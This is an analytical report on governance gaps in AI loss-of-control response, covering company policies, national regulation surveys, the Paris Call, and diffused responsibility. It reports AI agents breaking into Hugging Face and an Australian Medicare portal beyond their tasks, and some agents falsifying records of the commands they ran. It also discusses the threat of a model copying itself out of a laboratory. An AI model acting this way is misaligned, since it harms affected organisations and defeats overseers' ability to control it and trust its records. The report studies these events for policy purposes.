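Even the detailed policies contain little about what happens after a safeguard fails. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each has capability thresholds that trigger stricter safety measures, but these triggers apply within one company and treat hazards such as cyberattacks and biological weapons separately. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers or response procedures for cases that extend beyond one company or one type of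 hazard. One such case is a model that copies itself out of the laboratory but fails to improve itself, so nobody can tell how dangerous it is. The company, the cloud provider hosting it and the governments concerned might first discuss such a case while it was happening.

Mengesha attributes this neglect to incentives. Everyone benefits if the industry can absorb a failure, but a company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the full cost of doing so. Companies may also prefer vague plans, because a published plan limits what they can do later under competitive pressure. Experiments with games modelled on climate change suggest another obstacle. When players do not know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, they stop contributing to prevent it, even if they all want the cooperative outcome.

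Nuclear safety, public health and infrastructure protection have arrangements for this problem. The International Health Regulations, for instance, require states to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. For AI, Mengesha proposes a public registry where laboratories, cloud companies and government agencies would file their plans for given scenarios in advance, so that others could see where the plans conflict or leave gaps.

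Mengesha illustrates the paper's argument with three companies' policies but did not score a sample. A company whose policy doesn't mention an emergency plan may still have an unpublished one, though it would be of limited use for coordinating with parties that have never seen it. Companies can also weaken their promises without any legislature's consent. Mengesha notes that one of Anthropic's proposals would let a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same capability threshold without them.

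### What states have in place

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looks for each jurisdiction's strongest legal instrument in four areas, including systemic risk assessment, independent evaluation, and serious incident reporting. Only the EU has binding law on AI in general that covers all four. Chile and Nigeria have only proposals, and South Africa has nothing in any of the four areas.

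Japan and Kenya both have instruments on AI in general for every area, but none of them is binding. Japan is therefore level with the EU when any official instrument counts, but level with South Africa when only binding rules do.

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries more broadly, including the United States and China. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme, and the contributors included staff of Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. The researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, then rated it on 22 indicators using five tiers, from S (the highest) to D. They called the top two tiers "relatively stable arrangements".

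The reviewers counted a regulation as evidence only if it mentioned AI specifically, which excluded general cybersecurity law. For questions about implementation, they required records of action between January 2024 and August 2026, such as an enforcement decision or an emergency exercise. They did not cover military uses.

| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
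| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling the deployment of AI systems | 5 |

Governments are evidently more willing to write standards and attend meetings than to warn each other or stop a system, though the tier rules exaggerate the difference in places. A country can reach the top two tiers on deployment control only if it has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI product since 2024, so a government that has full powers but has never had reason to use them can get no higher than B. The figure of five countries therefore counts those that have used such powers, and more may hold them.

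The opposite problem affects independent verification, where more than 40% of the countries reached the top tiers. A voluntary certification scheme is enough for tier A if the authorities also publish its findings. A country could therefore qualify without any right to enter a frontier laboratory, even though verification would require that right in the case of loss of control.

Every country also counts equally in these totals, so a new reporting law in Ethiopia would add as much as one in the United States. Equal weighting makes sense for a study of general preparedness, but it is less informative about loss of control from frontier AI, where a few host governments matter far more than the rest. The World Internet Conference deliberately gives no overall country scores or rankings.

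### Why the results differ

| Review | Material | What earned credit | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes and Kemp | Institutions for eight hazards and two drivers | A mandate or rule that applied to the hazard | Two researchers, in prose |
| United Nations | Seven initiatives from outside the UN | A state's signature | An expert body, by counting |
| Scoring of April 2026 | 21 instruments, including company policies | Mentions, provisions and enforcement, on a rising scale | One analyst |
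| CSET and MIT | About 1,000 documents, mostly American | Text that addresses a risk | A language model, with human spot checks |
| World Internet Conference | Public records of 24 countries | Rules on AI and records of action | A research team with fixed criteria |

The two results on loss of control appear to conflict partly because company promises raise the scores for alignment and control in the April 2026 exercise. Rhodes and Kemp knew that companies and experts were working on safety, but still called the development of highly capable AI ungoverned because no international rule applied to it. The results are compatible, since a subject can receive plenty of attention while no outside body has authority over it.

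California's Senate Bill 53 shows how much an assessment depends on the scoring method. The law requires frontier developers to report loss-of-control incidents and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because it combines specific provisions with enforcement, it would earn a 3 for loss of control, the highest mark on the four-point scale from April 2026. The result is different if the law is judged by which of the seven governance functions it assigns to a body able to perform them.

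| Function | What the law provides for a large Californian developer | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company assesses its own models and sends the state summaries | In part |
| Standard-setting | Each company writes its own safety framework | No |
| Verification | No compulsory outside audit | No |
| Incident notification | The company reports critical incidents to the state | Yes |
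| Response | No special power to stop or withdraw a model | No |
| Investigation | No body with the task of establishing causes | No |
| Remedy or sanction | Financial penalties for breaking the law | Yes |

The same law thus gets full marks on the four-point scale but fills only two of the seven functions on the list, and partly fills a third. It fills none for a laboratory in China that does no business in California. Both results are correct, since the four-point scale shows that the legislature took loss of control seriously enough to attach penalties, while the list shows what remains undone. The World Internet Conference's criteria for incident reporting would give a third result. A legal duty and an official channel are enough for tier B, but tier A also requires a public record that the authorities have received or handled a specific incident.

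The choice of coder also affects the results. An analyst working alone can apply a scale consistently and still have a consistent bias. A language model can read a thousand documents but may make the same error in hundreds of them, as happened with "governance failure". Fixed criteria make a judgement easier for others to check, but the judgement then reflects any peculiarities in the criteria, such as the requirement that a country has restricted a product.

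### Findings that recur

Reviews using different methods have found weak enforcement. Rhodes and Kemp found that even hazards covered by treaties often lacked clear means of enforcement. The 2% figure from April 2026 and the EU's isolated position in the study of middle powers also suggest weak enforcement. In the World Internet Conference's assessment, fewer than 30% of countries had relatively stable arrangements for cross-border enforcement and related matters such as the mutual recognition of certificates.

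Reviewers using different material also found that preparation for a joint response is weak. Mengesha found little of it in company policies, and the April 2026 analyst found almost none in the 21 instruments. The World Internet Conference found only seven countries with relatively stable arrangements for warning each other and holding exercises, and about 40% with relatively stable arrangements for responding to incidents at home. This agreement is some evidence of a real weakness because one review deals with companies and another with states. It is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, since the reviewers drew on overlapping documents and may share assumptions about good governance.

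Other findings need independent checking. One person's scores are the only basis for the claim that company policies cover frontier risks better than the AI Act, and for the list of 11 neglected risks. The analyst published the scores, the excerpts behind them and the reasons for them, so someone else could repeat the scoring with fairly little effort. Mengesha's explanation of why companies neglect joint response is plausible but untested. Another company's policy might contain what these three companies' policies lack.

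### Texts and conduct

These studies measure what institutions have written, which may have little to do with what they do. A regulator can ignore a law it is supposed to enforce, and a laboratory can break its own policy or take precautions that no document requires. Among businesses in general, practice lags behind principle. The World Economic Forum reports that fewer than 1% of organisations have fully put responsible AI into practice in a comprehensive and anticipatory way. That figure covers organisations of all kinds, so it is weak evidence about the few companies that build frontier models.

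The objection weakens high scores more than it weakens findings that something is missing. A provision with penalties shows only that somebody could act, so the AI Act's scores are no evidence that the AI Office would step in during an emergency. Gaps are easier to establish from documents because mandates are written down. If no law or founding document gives any body the task of inspecting a group of laboratories, good conduct elsewhere does not create the authority to do it. A company may let inspectors in voluntarily, but it can also withdraw permission.

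The World Internet Conference sensibly requires records of action to measure conduct, but this method can detect only actions that a government has published. A finding of "no" means that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. Governments have good reasons to keep some emergency plans and intelligence exchanges secret, and the least open countries may look worse than they are.

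Incident databases record what went wrong rather than what someone promised, but incidents mostly come to light after a product is in use, so counting them would understate the dangers inside laboratories and between governments. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, compares seven ways governance can fail with the cases in one such database. The database had enough cases of only three: countries that benefit from others' restraint without sharing the burden, rules that nobody has the authority to enforce, and the uncontrolled spread of open models. The other four include the leaking of dangerous capabilities and rivalry that speeds up development.

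Emergency exercises let reviewers see how institutions act without waiting for a disaster. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, an exercise in which several countries tested how they would share information and move staff during a major outbreak. The World Internet Conference recommends joint exercises for AI. An exercise simulating an escaped model would show whether the officials named in each country's plan answer the phone, and whether they can reach someone at the laboratory with the authority to shut the system down.

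## How responsibility is shared until no body is accountable

Such an exercise might also show that every official had assumed someone else would call the laboratory. Each could truthfully say that the call had never been their job alone. This is *diffused responsibility*, in which many actors share a task and nobody can hold any one of them to account if it goes undone. It can arise even among competent, well-funded bodies that are willing to help.

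### Three meanings of responsibility

Suppose a town hires a lifeguard. The lifeguard is now responsible for watching over the swimmers, in the sense of having a task. If a swimmer drowns, the person responsible in the sense of blame may be a prankster who pushed the swimmer off the pier. The prankster had no task, while the lifeguard was busy saving someone else and did nothing wrong. Even a blameless lifeguard is still *accountable* to the town council. The lifeguard must explain what happened, and the council can change the rules or dismiss the lifeguard.

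If an AI system escapes from a private laboratory, blame may be easier to settle than task or accountability. Engineers who ignored two weeks of warning signs clearly deserve some blame, but that does not establish who was supposed to inspect the laboratory or which forum could have demanded an explanation while there was still time to act. When governments call AI safety a shared responsibility, they usually mean a shared task, and they often do not say who must answer for it.

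### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980) that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome of a government's decisions because so many officials contribute to them. One common solution is to blame the minister in charge, who may have known nothing about the decision. Another is to blame the whole organisation, which treats the clerk who objected like the official who pushed the decision through. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely. On his view, officials cannot excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same.

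Many parties would also share responsibility for an escaped model. The developer trained it, an outside evaluator may have passed it, a cloud company rented it servers, and a government chose not to regulate any of them. Thompson's approach could still determine each party's share of the blame, but only if someone investigates who knew what, and without an investigator each party can blame the others.

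Thompson was writing about officials within one government, where a legislature or court can usually summon all of them. No forum can summon everyone involved when they are in different countries. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke argues that diverging national rules make it harder for governments and companies to work with shared rules on attribution, responsibility and accountability when AI causes harm abroad. His examples include cancer-detection software that misdiagnoses patients in countries missing from its training data. In that case, at least a hospital chose to use the software, whereas a runaway AI system may have no user.

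### The regulatory commons

Thompson's problem arises after a failure, but the legal scholar William Buzbee explained in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) why regulators may not act on a problem in the first place. On a common pasture, herders overgraze because each keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but shares the damage with the others. Regulators with partial jurisdiction over a shared problem are instead tempted to use their powers too little, because a regulator that acts supplies all the staff and money and takes all the political hostility, but shares the benefit with the other regulators.

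For example, town councils, road builders, tax authorities and environmental agencies all influence urban sprawl, but none of them has enough control to stop it. Residents don't know whom to complain to, so no agency comes under much pressure. An agency that tries to stop sprawl and fails also attracts more criticism than one that never tried.

When the UN Security Council discussed the dangers of advanced AI in September 2026, many members similarly did not want the Council's work to impinge on other UN agencies that deal with AI, according to a former OECD chief of staff writing in IPS Journal. The writer cites the old saying that when everyone is in charge, no one is. The writer also says the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on common standards, works because its members do roughly the same job at home, whereas few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries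 can investigate or punish companies.

The members' restraint may also simply reflect the Council's mandate, which is limited to peace and security. Regulators often compete for popular tasks that bring money and status, as the International Telecommunication Union did when it sought a larger role in internet governance. But preventing loss of control over AI is less attractive because nobody sees a disaster that has been averted.

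### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed a simple version of this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose N bodies notice a danger, where N is at least two. If at least one of them acts, they all gain U. Each body that acts loses K, which is less than U. Each body decides without knowing what the others will do.

A body that acts always receives U − K, while one that abstains receives U if another body acts and nothing otherwise. If each body abstains with probability q, all N − 1 others abstain with probability q^(N−1), so abstaining is worth U(1 − q^(N−1)) on average.

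In an equilibrium, no body can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If all of them choose at random with the same q, acting and abstaining must be worth the same, because otherwise each body would simply take the better option:

U − K = U(1 − q^(N−1))

This gives q^(N−1) = K/U, and therefore

q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody acts if all N bodies abstain, which has the probability

q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

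If acting costs a fifth of what it gains each body, K/U is 0.2.

| Number of bodies | Chance that a given body abstains | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 20 | 92% | 18% |

Adding bodies makes failure more likely because each one relies more on the others. A single body would always act, since U exceeds K. As more bodies are added, the chance that nobody acts rises toward K/U, here 20%.

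The game has other equilibria, in which one particular body always acts and the rest never do. The rest have no reason to join in, and the acting body has no reason to stop, because it knows that nobody else will step in. The acting body receives U − K on average, as it does in the random equilibrium, while each of the others receives U instead of U − K. Choosing the body is the difficult part, and a mandate is one way to do it.

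#### Where the model fits badly

Several of the model's assumptions fail for states and agencies. In the model, one volunteer is enough, but a body that volunteers to inspect a foreign laboratory achieves nothing if the host government keeps it out. Inspection may therefore need several actors at once, while one volunteer is closer to being enough to issue a warning.

The bodies also differ greatly. The United States or China would lose much more than Norway by restraining a frontier company, though either could do it more effectively. Some governments doubt that the danger is real, so for them K may exceed U, and they would not act even if no other body could. Others might welcome the task for the budget that comes with it.

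Agencies can also talk to each other, watch what happens and change their minds. They may then act late rather than not at all, as each waits for another to go first. The delay is still dangerous if the system is copying itself in the meantime.

#### What people do in experiments

In the best-known experiment, from 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, where they heard another participant apparently suffer a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Each person was much less likely to help in the larger group, but if five such people decide independently, the chance that none of them helps is 0.69⁵, or about 16%, which is almost the same as the 15% chance that a lone listener doesn't help.

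Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith tested Diekmann's game with money at stake in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017). Participants volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. But contrary to the model, larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, because their members volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts. Richard Philpot and colleagues found a similar pattern in security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. They reported in 2020 that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and that someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

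In Diekmann's later experiments with unequal players, when volunteering cost one player less than the others, that player usually volunteered and the rest usually left it to them. People can therefore settle on who takes responsibility without a formal assignment if one candidate is obvious.

These results undermine the claim that more bodies mean more inaction. However, they concern individuals who saw an emergency in front of them and could act without permission. An agency that must first obtain a budget and a legal opinion has more reasons to wait. And even if somebody usually acts, when nobody does, there is still no one a forum could ask to explain why.

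### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. They produced a declaration whose official French version is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It describes protecting people from the risks of frontier AI as a "collective responsibility" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of those risks alone. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the complete text, which contains the following commitments.

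| What | Who owes it | To whom | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Policymakers, researchers and developers together | No one named | "committed to establishing" |
| Publishing non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared repository | All signatories | The public | "agree" |
| Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | Those authorities | "commit to ensure" |
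| Laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Policymakers | Those harmed, and companies | "recognize the need" |
| Disclosing models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | No one named | "commit" |
| Supporting independent evaluation | Developers | Qualified evaluators | "commit", "where appropriate" |
| Mechanisms to shut down models, including in training and internal use | Developers | No one named | "commit" |
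| Clear internal governance with independent oversight | Developers | No one named | "committed to working on" |
| Sharing information on serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents | Companies and governments | Each other | "recognize the value" |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policymakers | Employees and others with concerns | "commit" |

Only the promise to comply with national standards makes a signatory answerable to an existing forum with power over it, and the force of that promise depends on national law. A company whose government has set no standard for frontier models would have nothing to comply with. The Call provides no consequence for breaking the other promises. It sets no deadlines or review date, and names no one to check whether the signatories have kept their promises.

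The shutdown clause is the most useful for loss of control. It applies to training and internal use, which the EU's rules may not cover. But developers promise only to stop operations "within their control", and a model that has copied itself onto rented servers abroad is outside their control. The evaluation clause is weaker because developers must support outside evaluation only where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with their existing arrangements. A company that has always kept evaluators out might argue that it can continue to.

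The incident clause leaves the biggest gap because the signatories did not choose a body to receive warnings. They saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which postpones deciding both whether to have such a body and which one it would be. The whistleblower clause is much better because each government and its critics can tell whether it has opened a channel.

The French presidency's summary makes some of the commitments sound firmer than they are. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), policymakers committed to clarifying responsibility for large-scale harm, but in the text itself they only recognise that laws need to clarify it.

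#### Who signed

Even the list of signatories is uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) and four civil society signatories. The Dutch government's list, published the following morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI and the four civil society signatories.

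The Dutch list is later than the Canadian one, and the Canadian page describes its list as open to new endorsements, so three more states may have joined overnight. But the Dutch page dates all the signatures to 9 November, and its nine states are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders, according to ABC Color, took part in the meeting. A Dutch official may have copied the list of participants by mistake. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the first endorsers, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November. Because these accounts conflict, only the six countries can safely be treated as signatories.

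Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the American treasury secretary attended. The French and Dutch versions of the text include verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version omits the word, and no version assigns verification to anyone.

#### What a voluntary promise can do

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who heads a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the declaration, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

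Public promises still have some force. Journalists and legislators can quote them when a company falls short, and American consumer-protection law allows the Federal Trade Commission to pursue companies that deceive the public about what they do. Vague wording limits both kinds of pressure. A critic can easily show that a laboratory has no shutdown mechanism, but would struggle to show that it failed to support evaluation "where appropriate". Some of this vagueness was probably necessary to get competing companies to sign the same document. But the Call could still have named a recipient for incident reports, which would have been a small burden on the companies.

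### Whom experts hold responsible

The Call bases responsibility on each actor's role. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how large those roles should be. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. It covered 24 risks and seven kinds of actor. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

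Participants scored each actor's responsibility for each risk from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. "Governance actors", a category that combined governments, regulators and standards bodies, received a median of 4 or 5 for most risks. People affected by AI without necessarily using it mostly received 2 or 3, although participants considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Cloud and data companies received comparatively low scores.

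Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus only if more than 60% of participants chose the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. Participants reached consensus most often on the highest ratings, including those that held general-purpose developers responsible for most risks. They agreed much less about who was moderately responsible. The researchers think this disagreement is mainly about values, such as how far to hold a cloud company responsible for what its customers do, so more data would not resolve it.

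The survey also asked how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For AI misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, the average estimate was about 17% under current practices and 9% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures. The participants, 79% of whom came from Europe or North America, work on AI risk and may worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

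The survey has a more basic limit as a measure of accountability. The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, but collected only one score for all three. A 5 could mean that a developer ought to act, that only the developer can act, or that it causes the harm. Under any of these meanings, the score does not show who may demand an explanation from the developer. The survey also groups national regulators and the United Nations together as governance actors, so it cannot show which of them should contact the developer.

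When two actors share the top of the scale, each can also defer to the other. One participant considered governments even more responsible than companies because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. Another put developers first because they decide how to design the models. Both views are reasonable, but a company can use the first to justify waiting for regulation, and a regulator can use the second to justify waiting for the company. Saeri and colleagues add that commercial competition may weaken both at once, as companies cut back on precautions and press governments for looser rules. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards.

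### Sharing with named roles

Saeri and colleagues nevertheless see a possible strength in shared responsibility. When several actors each maintain their own safeguards, they provide defence in depth, so if one makes a mistake, the others may still prevent harm. On this view, the problem arises when no one defines what each actor is responsible for. Aid agencies addressed the same problem in their work with displaced people by naming a lead agency for each kind of help.

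Rescue at sea is a long-established example of a system in which many states share the work, but at any moment one of them has to act. Under a 1979 convention, coastal states divide the oceans into regions, each with a responsible rescue authority. Under international guidance, the rescue centre that first hears of an emergency keeps the case until the responsible centre accepts it.

The rule can still fail, as it did on 11 October 2013, when a boat carrying refugees from Libya sank in Malta's rescue region and more than 200 people died. The passengers had called Italy for hours, and the Italian authorities had told them to call Malta. An Italian navy ship was nearby. In 2021 the UN Human Rights Committee, which considers complaints under a human rights treaty, found that Italy had failed to respond promptly, even though the boat was in Malta's region. It did not decide the complaint against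 Malta because the victims' relatives had not first gone to the Maltese courts.

The defined roles did not save the passengers, but they made it much harder for Italy to avoid responsibility afterwards by pointing to Malta, because the duty to respond did not depend on whose region it was. The relatives could also complain to a forum, though it could not force Italy to pay. Governments could agree on a similar rule for AI emergencies, under which the first authority to learn of an escaped model must warn the others and remain responsible for the case until a named authority takes it over. The Paris Call would let an authority that received such a warning choose whom to tell, or whether to tell anyone.

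### When everyone relies on the owner

Naming one body as the owner is also risky, because in Diekmann's game the others stop acting once they know who will act, and everything depends on the owner. With the numbers used above, five bodies without an owner all fail to act 13% of the time. If an owner fails more often than that, perhaps because it misses the warning signs or gives in to political pressure, it's more likely that nobody acts than if there were no owner. Because the other four no longer bear the burden of acting, they would still be better off on average unless the owner failed more than 20% of the time, so they might tolerate a fairly unreliable one.

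The American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and authorities elsewhere relied heavily on its judgement, as was normal for an American design. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing. After two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, European regulators insisted on reviewing the design themselves before they let the aircraft fly again. Their earlier trust was reasonable, since the FAA had a good record and relying on it avoided much duplicated work. But that trust also meant that fewer people had looked closely at the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

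If states gave one body the lead on loss of control, companies might treat its silence as approval, and governments might cut their own testing institutes to save money. The lead body could discourage this by publishing what it had not examined as well as what it had. National regulators would also have to remain accountable to their parliaments for the laboratories on their territory, whatever the lead body concluded about those laboratories.

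## Who acted in the AI incidents of 2026, and under what mandate

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, which nobody had told them to attack. The known damage was small, but the incidents show who was required to act when a developer failed to control its models, who acted voluntarily, and what nobody did.

### The intrusions

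In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, later filed against OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and made it public. The next week, on 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

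On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The third case became known last, although it preceded the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

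Observers disagree about whether to call any of this loss of control. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objected that such language confuses autonomy with faulty incentives in a task the company had set. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also dismisses talk of "rogue" systems and blames OpenAI's testing. But careless testing can cause a company to lose control, so these objections concern the cause more than the result. On the scale Stix and colleagues proposed, the known harm would make all three cases deviations, which fall short of loss of control. The label has legal consequences because some reporting duties depend on how serious a loss of control was.

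### Eighty-four days

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This was 83 days after the agent entered the portal, early on 19 June in Australian time. Counting from the American date, 18 June, gives 84 days.

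The government's emails, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, allow a closer look. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching back through billions of test and training runs. The delay therefore had two parts:

- up to 54 days in which OpenAI apparently had not noticed the breach;
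- at least 29 days in which it knew and did not tell Australia.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before warning people, but had since learned that it was better to warn them with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

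The warning moved slowly through the government. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours after it was sent, in a daily check of an inbox for tips from the public. It confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. The institute heard only after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had contacted it. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity replied that his team had concentrated on the technical response. A briefing for the minister the day before had described the breach as low-impact, with no regulatory implications.

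Those nine days are some evidence that a reporting duty on companies would not have solved the problem. Services Australia responded as an agency with a vulnerable website should, but it treated the email as an ordinary security tip. Nobody had told its staff that an AI system acting against its developer's wishes was a different kind of event, or who else needed to know about it.

The agency also had its own reasons for keeping the matter quiet. Its head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. A government may want time to repair a system before other attackers hear about the incident, but such an agreement could also keep the news from other countries with similar systems.

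### What the reporting laws required

Reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident, so it is fairer to judge OpenAI from 12 August. Two US state laws and the EU's rules set deadlines that can be compared with OpenAI's 29 days.

| Rule | In force on 12 August 2026? | Time allowed | Latest date, had it applied | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Yes | 15 days | 27 August | State emergency services office |
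| EU AI Act | Yes | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that signed it | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | EU AI Office |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August | State authorities |

OpenAI's email came after every fixed date in the table. But probably none of these rules required it to report the Medicare breach.

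California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of these are a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The Medicare breach caused none of these harms.

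The fourth kind, which does not require a victim, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent in Australia got past the portal's defences, which is not the same as deceiving OpenAI.

It is easier to argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* says researchers who examined the attack found that some of the agents had falsified records of the commands they ran, on a small scale. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so the law's exception for tests of deception probably does not apply. OpenAI could still argue that small falsifications did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. If the law applied, OpenAI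 had 15 days from discovery to inform the state. Outsiders have no right to see whether it did, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The emergency services office must publish anonymised totals, but only from January 2027.

California's duty to report therefore mainly covers incidents in which people have already suffered serious harm, and leaves out most near misses. The law also provides no way for a report to reach a foreign victim. State officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

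The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reading aggregate health statistics hardly qualifies. The model was also unreleased, so it is again uncertain whether the Act's exemption for research applies. The Hugging Face attack is again the stronger case because one of the two models involved was already public, as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, whose five-day reporting limit covers cyberattacks. But it could dispute that this attack was serious enough to report, and even a prompt report would have gone to Brussels, which the Act does not require to warn governments outside the EU.

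The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and before OpenAI's email to Australia. Since then it has been able to demand information from makers of general-purpose models, with fines for false or incomplete answers. It can also evaluate a model and require its maker to restrict or withdraw it. These powers are much stronger than those any UN body has over AI companies. But the Act does not oblige the office to use them, so the office can decide whether to request information about the summer's incidents.

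Illinois legislators passed Senate Bill 315 only in 2026. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), it is the first law in the United States to require outside safety auditors. This requirement would help more with verification than with warning foreign governments. Under the state's general rule, a law that doesn't specify an effective date takes effect no earlier than the following January, so the law was probably not yet in force in August.

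On 4 September the legislators who wrote the AI reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to negotiate a joint safety framework with outside verification. They did not think those laws were enough and expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they insisted that the framework would not replace legislation.

### Who performed the seven functions

| Function | Who performed it | Basis |
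|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | OpenAI and Anthropic; the UN scientific panel | Mostly the companies' choice; the panel's mandate |
| Standard-setting | OpenAI, for its own tests and warnings | Choice |
| Verification | No outside body before the intrusions | – |
| Incident notification | Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic | Apparently choice |
| Response | Hugging Face, OpenAI and Services Australia | Responsibility for their own systems |
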